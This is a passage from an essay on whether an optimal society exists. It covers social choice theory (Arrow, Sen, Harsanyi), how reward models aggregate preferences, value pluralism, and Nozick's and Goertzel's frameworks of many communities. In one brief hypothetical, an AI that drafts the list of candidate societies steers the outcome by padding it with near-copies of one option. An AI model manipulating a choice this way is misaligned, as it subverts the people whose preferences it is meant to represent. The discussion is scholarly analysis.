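A lasting solution therefore probably requires limits on reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would impose limits, such as quotas or a deposit large enough to meet each child's needs. They argue that similar rules could be fair to digital minds. According to Smith, Bostrom thinks that population control has to work across nations because land is finite. Exceptions would be dangerous, since a single digital mind whose copies doubled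 every year would have more than ten billion descendants within 34 years. But an authority strong enough to prevent such growth everywhere could also abuse its power, and people might have no way to remove it.

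## When a best society exists and when it does not

Premise 5 is that some ranking of societies puts one of them at the top. A clear ranking can still have no top, just as there is no largest number below 1. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on both the ranking and which societies are feasible.

### Rankings with a top

Suppose a planner has a finite list of societies and a ranking of them that is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, of any two societies, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. The planner can compare the first two societies, keep the better one (or either one if they tie), compare it with the third, and so on down the list. The last society kept is at least as good as every other, so it is optimal. Other societies may tie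 with it, so there can be more than one best society.

The list could also be infinite, because tax rates and temperatures vary continuously. If a finite set of numbers describes each society, there is still a best one as long as the feasible set is closed and bounded and the ranking is continuous. Closed means that the set includes its edges, and bounded means that none of the numbers can grow without limit. Continuous means, roughly, that a tiny change in a society never makes its value jump. If value can jump, there may be no best option. Suppose a glass of wine is better the fuller it is, but a glass filled to the brim spills and is worthless. No level is best, because any level below the brim leaves room for a little more.

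By the Bekenstein bound, a finite region has finitely many distinguishable states, and a society can pass through only finitely many of them in a limited time. A civilisation with a finite region and a final deadline therefore has a finite set of possible histories. Any complete and transitive ranking of those histories has at least one best history, provided that it ranks indistinguishable histories equally. No planner could read through so many histories, so the best society may be impossible to find even though it exists.

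### Endless time, endless space and infinite value

The argument fails without a deadline. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves for ever. No day is the best day to open it, because a later day would always be better, but never opening it is the worst choice.

A civilisation could face the same choice if it saved its energy for one great era and kept finding better ways to use it. Suppose the era is worth 100 − 50/*n* if it begins in year *n*, and nothing if it never begins. It is then worth 50 if it begins in year 1, 95 in year 10 and 99.5 in year 100. A government that asked each year whether to begin now or next year would always wait, and so would get nothing. It could get close to 100 by picking a late date and keeping to it. If the era's value grew without limit, even a late date would fall far short of later ones. At 50*n*, for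 instance, waiting twice as long would always double the value.

A deadline solves the problem in both versions, because the last possible date is then the best. Physics probably provides one. In 1979 Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation could think for ever on a finite store of energy by working more and more slowly as the universe cooled. Astronomers have since discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which counts against his scheme because the surroundings would never cool below a minimum temperature.

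An infinite universe creates a different problem, with the ranking itself. Imagine infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one universe the even-numbered people are happy and the odd-numbered people are miserable. In another, persons 3, 7, 11 and every fourth person after that are happy too. Nobody is worse off in the second universe and infinitely many people are better off, so it seems better. But each universe has infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, so renumbering the people in one would give the pattern of the other. An impartial ranking, which ignores who is who, must therefore rank the two universes equally, and this conflicts with the Pareto test.

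Accelerating expansion makes this less of a threat because it also limits how far any spacecraft or signal can ever travel. A civilisation's choices therefore affect only a finite region, and it can compare societies by the differences they make there.

If everlasting bliss had infinite value, a one-in-a-million chance and a 99% chance of it would both have infinite expected value. A planner who maximised expected value would therefore have no reason to prefer the 99% chance.

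In a related dispute about God, Leibniz argued in his *Theodicy* (1710) that this must be the best of all possible worlds, because if there were no best one, God would have had no reason to create any. A common objection is that God could always have added one more happy creature. This objection doesn't carry over to societies, because a planner with limited matter and energy can't always add another. Leibniz's inference is doubtful in any case, since the owner of the wine has an excellent reason to open it on some day even though no day is best.

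### Optimal and maximal societies

A finite list isn't enough if the ranking is incomplete. Suppose that a planner compares three societies:

| Society | Average lifespan | Who makes the major decisions |
|---|---|---|
| North | 110 years | An AI |
| South | 90 years | The citizens |
| West | 85 years | An AI |

The planner values long lives and self-government, so North and South are both better than West. But even after thinking as hard as possible, the planner can't conclude that either North or South is at least as good as the other. Neither is optimal, because an optimal society must be at least as good as every other. (If they were tied, both would be optimal.) Both are maximal, because no feasible society is better than either.

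The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that reasoned choice requires only a maximal option, meaning one that no other available option is better than. In his example, a man can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people, but not both. Sen thinks the man might complete his reasoning and still be unable to rank the two choices. He would nonetheless have good reason to prevent one of the attacks rather than let both happen.

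Sen distinguishes this "assertive" incompleteness from the "tentative" kind, which more information or thought could remove. Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't tell which of two haystacks is better, is an example of the tentative kind. One haystack probably is better, but the ass should eat from either instead of waiting to find out. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Learning more about societies can help an AI fill the gaps in a tentative ranking, but not those in an assertive one.

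Even where no optimal society exists, a learner could still reach a maximal one. Suppose it moves only to societies better than its present one and the ranking has no cycles. It can never return to a society it has left, so on a finite list it must eventually stop. If no trap has blocked its way, it stops at a maximal society. Which one it reaches may depend on luck, since a learner starting from West could end up in North or South depending on which improvement it tried first.

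The learner must move only to societies that are better than its current one. If it also accepted societies that were merely not worse, it could move from a version of North with lifespans of 111 years to South, and then from South to the original North. Neither step would take it to a society worse than the one it had just left, but after both, everyone would have lost a year of life and gained nothing.

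"Maximal" can also be a very low standard. If we rank societies by the Pareto test, all 101 ways of dividing the whole harvest between Ana and Ben are maximal, including those in which one of them starves. The significance of being maximal depends on how many pairs of societies the ranking can compare.

### Voting in circles

One way to get a fuller ranking is to build it from the rankings of the people who would live in the society. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each rank three possible societies, one with great cities, one with vast wilderness and one devoted to space travel.

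| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cities | Wilderness | Space |
| Ben | Wilderness | Space | Cities |
| Cara | Space | Cities | Wilderness |

Ana and Cara prefer cities to wilderness. Ana and Ben prefer wilderness to space. Ben and Cara prefer space to cities. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes has great power over the result. If the group first chooses between cities and wilderness, cities win that vote but lose the next one to space. If it starts with wilderness against space, the final winner is cities, and if it starts with space against cities, the final winner is wilderness.

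If each of the three were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, their majority preferences would form a cycle only about 6% of the time. Cycles become more common with more options, and they are easy to produce when people divide something. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share 100 sacks of grain, and each wants as much as possible. If Ana and Ben get 50 each and Cara gets none, Ana and Cara would prefer a split of 60 for Ana, none for Ben and 40 for Cara. Ben and Cara would prefer 0, 40 and 60 to that, and Ana and Ben would then prefer to return to 50, 50 and 0. A larger harvest wouldn't help, because the same proportions would produce the same cycle.

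Cycles disappear if everyone judges the options on a single scale. Suppose the only issue is the tax rate, and each person likes rates less the further they are from a personal favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other rate in a majority vote. But whole societies differ in too many ways to be placed on one scale.

### Arrow's theorem

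Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method could do better than majority voting. He was looking for a rule that turns people's rankings into a ranking for society and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out in their modern form:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, so there are no cycles.
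3. If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
5. Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, not on what they think of a third option. This condition is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options and finitely many people. One proof starts with a large group that can get its way and keeps shrinking the group:

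1. Everyone together can get their way on any pair, by the third condition.
2. Suppose some group gets its way on A over B even when everyone else disagrees. Let its members rank A above B above C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. Society ranks A above B because of the group's power, and B above C because everyone does. It must therefore rank A above C. Only the group needs to prefer A to C, and by independence B's position can't matter, so the group also gets its way on A over C. Similar steps extend its power to every pair.
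3. Split such a group in two. Let one part rank A, B, C, let the other part rank B, C, A, and let everyone outside the group rank C, A, B. This is Condorcet's cycle, with blocs in place of Ana, Ben and Cara.
4. The whole group prefers B to C, so society ranks B above C. If society also ranks A above C, the first part has got its way alone. If not, society must rank B above A, and the second part has got its way alone.
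5. Either way, a smaller group now has all the power. Repeating the split leaves one person, who is a dictator.

The result depends mostly on transitivity and independence. Independence requires society to rank each pair of options separately, and transitivity then links the pairs, so whoever can decide the ranking of one pair can decide the ranking of all of them.

Relaxing the conditions helps only in some cases. Allan Gibbard showed that if society's indifference doesn't have to be transitive, the resulting rules give each member of some group a veto. Dropping independence allows the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it. This method is open to tactical voting, and Borda reportedly answered complaints about it by saying that his scheme was for honest people. In a Stanford Encyclopedia example with three voters and four candidates, B beats A by 11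 points to 10. If the one voter who prefers A moves B from second place to last, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to have people grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible". Society can then rank the options by their median grade and meet versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem does not cover grading. The method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good", so it already involves some comparison between people.

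### Sen's liberal paradox

Even agreement between people can conflict with their freedom. In 1970 Sen imagined two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives their rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

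A liberal society lets each man decide what he reads. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so society should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" should rank above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto test "Prude reads it" should rank above "Lewd reads it". These three judgements form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can handle every set of preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say on even one private matter each.

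The paradox arises because each man cares more about the other's reading than about his own. It would not arise if people cared only about their own choices, but nobody can design a society on the assumption that they will. Some critics reply that a right is a freedom to act, not a power over society's ranking, so Lewd may read and Prude may abstain. That protects both men's rights but leaves them with an outcome they both like less than another. An AI told to avoid any such outcome might have to make Prude read the book.

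### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

The main reply to Arrow is that he gave his rules too little information. A ranking doesn't show how much anyone gains or loses. Arrow left this information out on purpose because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

Sen showed that measuring each person's welfare on a separate scale doesn't help. If Ana's welfare rises by 10 on her scale and Ben's falls by 5 on his, nobody can tell which change is larger. But limited comparisons of welfare between people make new rules possible, including the three that Ana and Ben could use to divide their grain.

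| Rule | What the planner has to know |
|---|---|
| Help the worse-off person | Whether Ana is better or worse off than Ben |
| Add welfare up | Whether Ana's gain is larger than Ben's loss |
| Multiply welfare | Each person's gains on their own scale, and where zero lies on it |

Multiplying the two people's numbers doesn't require knowing how one person's units compare with the other's. If Ana's numbers are all ten times as large, every product is ten times as large too, and the order stays the same.

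If people's welfare can be compared, Arrow's obstacle is therefore removed, but there are still several rules to choose from. In 1978, Deschamps and Gevers proved that when welfare is fully comparable, a short list of further conditions leaves only two kinds of rule: those that add up welfare, and those that give absolute priority to the worst-off person and use the next worst-off to break ties.

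### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi thought he could show in 1955 that adding up is the only reasonable rule. His argument uses lotteries, meaning prospects whose outcome depends on chance. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three assumptions:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall follows expected utility theory, so it is equivalent to averaging the utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
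2. The same is true of the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

From these assumptions, Harsanyi proved that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

A coin toss shows why other rules fail. Suppose one plan gives Ana and Ben a utility of 5 each. Under another, a coin toss decides which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each person has an expected utility of 5 under both plans, so the plans are equally good for each of them and, by the third assumption, equally good overall. Adding utilities gives 10 in every case, but multiplying them gives 25 for the first plan and zero for the second, since one person gets nothing however the coin lands.

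The same example suggests an objection to the third assumption. The coin toss is certain to leave one person with everything and the other with nothing, so someone who thinks equality matters in itself can judge it worse than the safe plan.

Another objection is that the utilities may not measure welfare. On a scale where Ben's worst outcome is 0 and his best is 1, a quiet life has a utility of 0.7 if he is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. This number reflects how Ben values risks, and Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that it need not match how much welfare he gets. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this kind of doubt "the standard objection". Greaves replies that before decision theory, nobody had defined "well-being" precisely enough to determine how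 much better one outcome is than another. If that is right, Harsanyi's numbers are a reasonable way to make the word precise, and there is no other quantity for them to misrepresent.

Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem doesn't fix the weights. Suppose one society gives Ana a utility of 0.9 and Ben 0.4, while another gives her 0.5 and him 0.7. With equal weights, the first society ranks higher, with a total of 1.3 against 1.2. If Ben's utility counts double, the second ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.7. Both sets of weights satisfy all three assumptions. Weighting Ana and Ben equally treats the gap between her worst and best outcomes as equal to the gap between his, which the theorem doesn't justify. Harsanyi's argument supports adding utilities, but comparing them between people needs a separate justification.

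### Could a science of minds settle the comparison?

An AI that understood brains far better than we do might help supply it, but how much the AI could contribute depends on what welfare is.

If welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, the AI would have to infer the strength of each person's feelings from physical evidence. It could learn which brain activity goes with stronger pain in Ana, since she can compare her own pains, and then look for the same activity in Ben. This inference is reasonable when the two brains are alike, and we already rely on something similar when we judge that a broken leg is worse for one person than a scratch is for another. It is much weaker for digital minds built on different principles.

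If welfare is getting what one wants, the AI could put everyone's best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0. But this gives the same range to a woman who has only mild preferences and a man who desperately wants to escape torture. It also rewards expensive tastes, because someone who is miserable without rare wine would need more resources to reach the same level. Objective lists make comparison easiest, because health and knowledge can be observed, but someone has to write the list and decide how much each item counts.

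Better knowledge of minds would therefore settle many particular comparisons, but not what to compare or how much weight to give each person. Even giving everyone equal weight is a value judgement, as Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. Ana and Ben would still have to choose among their three rules for dividing the grain, even if we had a complete science of them both.

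### Whose preferences an AI should follow

AI developers already combine people's preferences, usually without describing it as voting. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to a hidden ballot. It argues for using social choice theory because people will continue to disagree, so developers have to choose a principled way to combine their views.

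Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in this hidden ballot, the reward model's scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count if data is unlimited and the model is free to score each answer separately. The method therefore favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide opinion, even if a majority prefers a divisive one.

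It also has the Borda count's weaknesses. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add C, a rewording of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. Three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B gets 7 points and A gets 6. Adding a near-copy of B has made B win, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce near-copies. An AI that drew up the list of possible societies could influence the choice by including many variations on one of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

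Real reward models can't score every answer separately, because they have to generalise to answers nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple kind of reward model can give the lower of two scores to the answer everyone prefers. This can happen because the model fits one set of parameters to all the comparisons at once, so other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), researchers have restored some guarantees by adapting a voting rule to such models.

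The comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies everyone's welfare together ranks the first answer higher. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, since the vote is even in both cases. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them.

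Halpern and colleagues measure the possible damage as the worst-case ratio of the highest available welfare to the welfare a method achieves. This ratio depends on η (eta), which describes how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. When η is 100, someone who would gain a twentieth of the whole welfare scale from the better answer picks it about 99% of the time. For large η, the ratio for standard reward learning is at least about η. A "maximal lottery" lowers it to about η/2, the lowest ratio that any method can guarantee with one comparison per person.

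A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other answer would beat it on average in a majority vote. For Ana, Ben and Cara, it gives cities, wilderness and space a one-in-three chance each. This suits a chatbot, which answers similar questions millions of times and can give each view its share. It works less well for choosing a society, because if the choice can't be undone, there is only one draw. Whichever option came up, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

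Rosenfeld and Xu observe that research on aligning language models has not yet made welfare an explicit design principle, although welfare is its purpose. Even if it did, social choice theory would not determine whose welfare counts. Arrow's framework starts with a fixed list of people, and AI developers start with whichever annotators they hire. An AI choosing between whole societies would have no such list. Its choice would affect who is ever born, which brings in the conflicts that Arrhenius proved. Some of the voters might also be digital minds that could copy themselves before the votes were counted.

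## Value pluralism and the case for many societies

Arrow and Harsanyi studied how to combine many people's views. Premise 5 could also fail for a single planner with perfect information if nobody can rank the things that make a society good against one another. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one measure. Monists think a single measure, such as welfare, underlies them all.

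### Berlin's argument

In 1988 The New York Review of Books printed an address in which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that a perfect society is incoherent as well as unattainable. In his account, most Western thinkers since Plato had assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. The answers about how to live would then add up to a description of the perfect life, even if only God knew it. Berlin's case against this picture runs as follows:

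1. People pursue several things for their own sake, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy.
2. Some of these conflict. A judge who gives an offender the full punishment he deserves can't also show him mercy by reducing it.
3. The conflict comes from what justice and mercy are. Anyone who says that they never clash in a perfect world is using the words to mean something else.
4. No higher standard settles how much of one value to give up for another. Berlin took this idea from Machiavelli, who thought that a strong republic needed pagan ambition and that Christian humility would ruin it, but offered no standard for choosing between the two moralities.
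5. A society that contains every good thing in full is therefore like a triangle with four sides.

Step 3 is true of only some conflicts. In one of Berlin's examples, an artist creates a masterpiece while his family lives in squalor. A rich society could house the family, and most of the conflict would disappear. The judge's problem is the same at any level of wealth. Technology could therefore remove many of the conflicts people face today, but the rest would prevent any society from having every good in full.

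But premise 5 doesn't require such a society. Ana and Ben can't both have all 100 sacks of grain, yet each of their three rules gives a best division. A monist can accept the first three steps and look for the best compromise between justice and mercy. The threat to premise 5 comes from step 4, the step Berlin argues for least. He recommends trade-offs in which no priority is final, and he suspects that utilitarian solutions do good more often than not.

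Pluralism differs from relativism, which treats values as tastes, like a preference for coffee over champagne. Berlin thought values were objective. A modern reader can condemn the cruelty of Homer's Greeks and still see how someone could live well by their ideals. Berlin also thought the number of values was limited, because nobody could make sense of a person who worshipped trees simply because they were made of wood.

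The conflicts between values that Berlin describes can arise within one well-informed person, such as the judge, without either value being a mistake. Pluralism is therefore more than the observation that people disagree. If two historians disagree about the date of a battle, at least one of them is wrong, and better evidence could show which.

Berlin wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that once people agree on their ends, the remaining questions are technical ones that experts or machines can answer. If value pluralism is right, choosing between ultimate ends is not a technical question, and no AI could settle it, however intelligent.

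### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use "incommensurable" in a weak and a strong sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. In the weak sense, two things are incommensurable if no scale shows how much better one is than the other. Someone may be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say by how much. This is compatible with premise 5, which requires only a ranking. In the strong sense, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz used in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

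A small improvement to one option can show that two options are not equally good. In the earlier example of North (110 years of life under an AI) and South (90 years of life with self-government), the planner judges neither to be better.

1. Suppose that North and South are equally good.
2. Improve North slightly, so that people there live one month longer. The new North is better than the old one.
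3. Whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other as well. The new North must therefore be better than South.
4. But the planner doesn't think that one extra month settles the choice between long life and self-government.
5. So North and South were not equally good.

A true tie behaves differently. Someone who is indifferent between two £10 notes will prefer whichever comes with an extra penny.

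Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis about how judges decide cases, argues that even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct choice. Suppose reasonable people can value self-government at anything from 5 to 40 extra years of life. South is then as good as an AI-run society with a lifespan somewhere between 95 and 130 years. North would be worse than South if its people lived less than 95 years and better if they lived more than 130. The planner cannot rank the two anywhere in between, so raising North's lifespan from 110 to 125 years would not settle the choice.

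### Chang's fourth relation

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks Raz's definition overlooks a possibility. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". One of her examples is a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

Chang uses the small-improvement test to rule out "better", "worse" and "equally good", then uses a second argument, the chaining argument, to show that the options are still comparable. For our two societies, the chaining argument starts with a version of North where people live to only 30. South is clearly better than this version, so the two are comparable. We then lengthen life in North by one year at a time. According to Chang, such a small change in a single respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. After 80 steps,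 people in North live to 110, and North must still be comparable with South.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's chaining argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. If "comparable" is vague like "heap", the chaining argument is probably unsound for the same reason. If "comparable" is precise, a believer in incomparability can say that comparability stops at some exact lifespan, perhaps 95 years, and Chang has assumed that it doesn't.

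Vagueness could also explain the small-improvement test. John Broome thinks that "better than" has a blurred boundary in hard cases, as "bald" does. Chang accepts that the test doesn't rule this out and gives separate arguments against it. The gap in the planner's ranking may also be only tentative, in Sen's sense, in which case an AI could help fill it.

Whether North and South are incomparable or on a par, neither is optimal, but a third society could still be better than both. The planner would rank a society where people live to 110 and govern themselves above North and South, without having to decide what self-government is worth. Pluralism therefore defeats premise 5 only if the values also conflict in practice. They would if, for example, people in North lived longer because the AI enforced health rules that voters would repeal.

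Even then, some rankings remain, so a planner who gives up on finding the best society can still rule out many bad ones. Parfit (1991), writing about Berlin, described "imprecise equality", in which things are in the same league and none is better than the others, but they are not exactly equal. Great artists from different traditions can be imprecisely equal and still be better than minor ones. Similarly, West, with its shorter lives under an AI, is still worse than both North and South.

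### What everyday choices reveal

Monists reply that people make these trade-offs every day. A woman who turns down an extra £3,000 a year because the job would keep her away from her children seems to value that time at more than £3,000. Governments decide how much to spend on safer roads, which puts an implicit price on a life. From enough such choices, an AI could work out how much of each value people will give up for another, and use that to rank whole societies.

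The pluralist can answer that choosing an option doesn't show it was better. If a woman is choosing between two jobs that are on a par, she still has to pick one, and picking the other would have been no mistake. The small-improvement test can help to distinguish parity from near-indifference. If she had a complete ranking and was close to indifferent, adding £100 to the pay of the job she turned down would change her decision. If adding £100, £500 or £1,000 leaves her just as torn, her choice didn't reveal an exact price.

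The monist is often right, and Berlin agreed that people in different societies share many judgements about good and evil. But everyday choices are a poor guide to the comparison that premise 5 requires, because they involve small changes to a familiar life. The leading candidates for the best society would each have an enormous amount of one thing, such as longevity or self-government, at the expense of something else, and nobody has made a choice like that.

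### Nozick's framework

If no single society is best, a world could contain many, and people could choose among them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) develops this idea from a thought experiment. You can create any world you like, including its people, but they can leave for worlds of their own. You can't make serving you their greatest desire. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

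You couldn't remain an absolute monarch in a stable world, because your subjects would create the same world without you. You also wouldn't have to accept a bad deal, because people in other worlds would compete for you by offering more, up to the full value of what you contributed. Nozick concludes that people in a stable world receive the value of what they contribute, unless they all agree on some other way of sharing.

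The real-world counterpart is a wide range of communities that people can join, leave and reshape. Nozick calls this the "framework" and equates it with a minimal state, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. The communities themselves may ban books or require members to share everything equally, as long as members joined freely and can leave.

He gives three reasons for the framework. The first is that people differ. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses, Frank Sinatra and the Buddha, among others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. The second is that people who share the same values may still weigh them differently. Suppose 60 people want a quiet farming village and 40 want a city. Each would rate life in their favourite at 10 out of 10, life in the other at 2, and life in a medium-sized town at 6. A single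 community leaves either some people at 2 or everyone at 6, while two communities put everyone at 10. This is better for each person, so judging it an improvement doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's.

Nozick's third reason applies even if one kind of society is best for everyone. Someone still has to find it, and he doubts that anyone could design it in advance, any more than a group of cavemen could have designed the best society for all time. He prefers a "filter", in which people try out communities, leave or change the ones they dislike and copy the ones that work. Building a filter takes less knowledge than designing the ideal society, because people can reject what they dislike without being able to describe the ideal. He adds that people have to test a community by living in it, since a computer simulation isn't enough.

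The idea has recently returned in discussions of advanced AI. Ramsahoye traces MacAskill's concept of "viatopia", a state of society in which many moral views can flourish, back to Nozick's framework.

### Goertzel's meta-society

In *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?*, Goertzel (2010) goes further than Nozick and argues that an arrangement of this kind, which he calls a meta-society, is close to optimal. In the version published by IEET, groups that want to found a city-state join a queue for free land, which an algorithm can allocate. A city-state that loses too many people can lose its land to a new group. The central government collects a low tax, polices the environment and enforces rules that forbid city-states from imprisoning their residents or invading or robbing each other.

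Just as AIXI considers every possible program, the meta-society searches through social orders. With plentiful resources and a very large population, Goertzel's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some social order, X, is better than the meta-society.
2. People would recognise that X is better.
3. They could then set up X in their own city-states, with several of them cooperating if necessary.
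4. The meta-society would soon closely resemble X, so X can be only slightly better.

If one city-state in the meta-society makes a ruinous mistake, the others survive and can learn from it, an advantage that a single civilisation lacks. The argument for near-optimality still has gaps at steps 2 and 3, and some of its background assumptions are doubtful.

**Orders that need everyone.** People can't copy a social order in one city-state if it works only when everybody takes part. Suppose ten people live together, one of whom harvests 100 sacks of grain a year and the others 10 each. If they share equally, each gets 19. But the most productive member can move to a city-state that lets him keep his 100 sacks, which leaves the others with 10 each. Even if nine of the ten see that equal sharing is better, free exit prevents it unless the tenth is willing to stay. We would expect this from Nozick's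 thought experiment, because competition gives people what they contribute.

Nozick could reply that forcing the tenth person to stay would violate that person's rights. This reply relies on Nozick's theory of rights, but Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that the case for the framework was supposed to work without that theory. Bader adds that if a community can't survive without a particular member, forcing that person to stay may bring more people closer to the life they want.

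Some people also have wishes about how everyone lives, such as a hope that the whole world will share their faith. Bader observes that no arrangement can satisfy all such wishes at once. The framework can satisfy everyone's wishes about their own community, and he argues that this is the largest non-arbitrary set of wishes that can always be satisfied together. But it gives no weight to what people want for other communities, including a wish that children there should not go hungry.

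**Harm between communities.** Goertzel assumes that resources are so plentiful that one city-state's pollution doesn't matter to another, and he admits that environmental protection is difficult without this abundance. Abundance helps less with dangers that spread. If each of 1,000 city-states had a one-in-a-million chance every year of releasing something that destroyed them all, such as an engineered disease, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be 63%. A central government could ban the dangerous research, but each ban would remove some possible social orders from the search. Land would also become scarce if even one city-state kept doubling its population.

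A community can be stable even if its members consider another one better, because moving can mean giving up things they value. Suppose a woman rates her present community at 60 and another at 80, but leaving her friends and home would subtract 30. She stays, because moving would leave her with only 50. Bader adds that people can fail to coordinate. A hundred people might all want to found a new town and never do so, because each is waiting for the others to go first.

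Cheap transport and translation would make it easier to move to another community, but people would still have to leave their friends. Nozick concedes that "leave if you don't like it" is much harsher than "don't join", especially when a community changes after someone has settled there. He suggests that people could demand a contract that compensates them if the community changes. Bader argues that a government could also subsidise moving, which would take it beyond the minimal state. Nozick's argument therefore doesn't settle which kind of government would come closest to utopia, which is an empirical question.

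People also dispute what members owe when they leave a community. Nozick mentions someone who was educated at the community's expense after promising to use the skills there, and someone who leaves behind family obligations or an unserved punishment. He offers no rule for these cases.

**Children and closed communities.** Children don't choose where they are born. Nozick thinks they must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he recognizes that a strict community may not want its children to hear about a sexually permissive one a hundred miles away. He leaves the problem open. Goertzel suggests that the central government could run city-states for orphans and outcasts. He finds no solution for city-states that brainwash their residents. He considers requiring free access to the media but decides this would interfere too much with the city-states' freedom. One city-state he describes tells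 its citizens nothing about the outside world and revokes the citizenship of anyone who leaves.

Bader shows how serious this gap is. If a community counts as a utopia whenever its members wouldn't prefer another, its leaders can create a utopia by brainwashing dissatisfied members, or even by killing them, since the test considers only those still alive. The people engineered to be content with a bowl of rice pose the same problem on a smaller scale. A rule against force can rule out the killing, but explaining what is wrong with the brainwashing requires a standard other than the members' own preferences.

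**Recognising the better order.** Step 2 requires people to notice that X is better, although its benefits may take generations to appear. Bader lists false beliefs and weakness of will among the things that can keep people in the wrong community. People may also experiment too little. Nozick says people are free to stagnate, and acknowledges that a government might get more experiments by taxing those who don't try anything new. A filter based on membership also selects for whatever keeps members, so a city-state with addictive entertainment could grow faster than one where people lived better.

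Pluralism creates a deeper difficulty for this step. If North and South are incommensurable, people can't recognise which is better, because there is no fact about it. The framework is still worth wanting because it can let each person live in whichever they choose. But Goertzel's conclusion that no order is much better than the meta-society assumes a ranking of social orders, and he doesn't say what the ranking measures. If "better" means better by each resident's own standards, his argument is more plausible, but it shows only that people would tend to get the communities they want.

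A central authority has to stop city-states from conquering one another and from preventing residents from leaving, but one strong enough to do this could also impose its own idea of utopia on all of them. Nozick calls controlling such an authority a difficult and important problem, and says he has nothing special to add to existing work on federations and checks and balances. Goertzel assumes that everyone has roughly equal power and intelligence, or that any far more powerful agents are willing to obey the central government. He suggests that a benevolent superhuman AI could be that government. One agent would then control the whole arrangement, and residents who came to doubt its benevolence could not escape it by moving to another city-state.

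People also can't each choose their own framework. Nozick suggests that different regions could try slightly different versions, but they would still need some common rules, and those rules favour some of Berlin's values over others. A framework with free exit and no transfers between communities puts liberty ahead of equality. Someone who would put equality first can find a city-state whose members share everything, but it may be poor, and a rich neighbouring city-state would have no obligation to help it.

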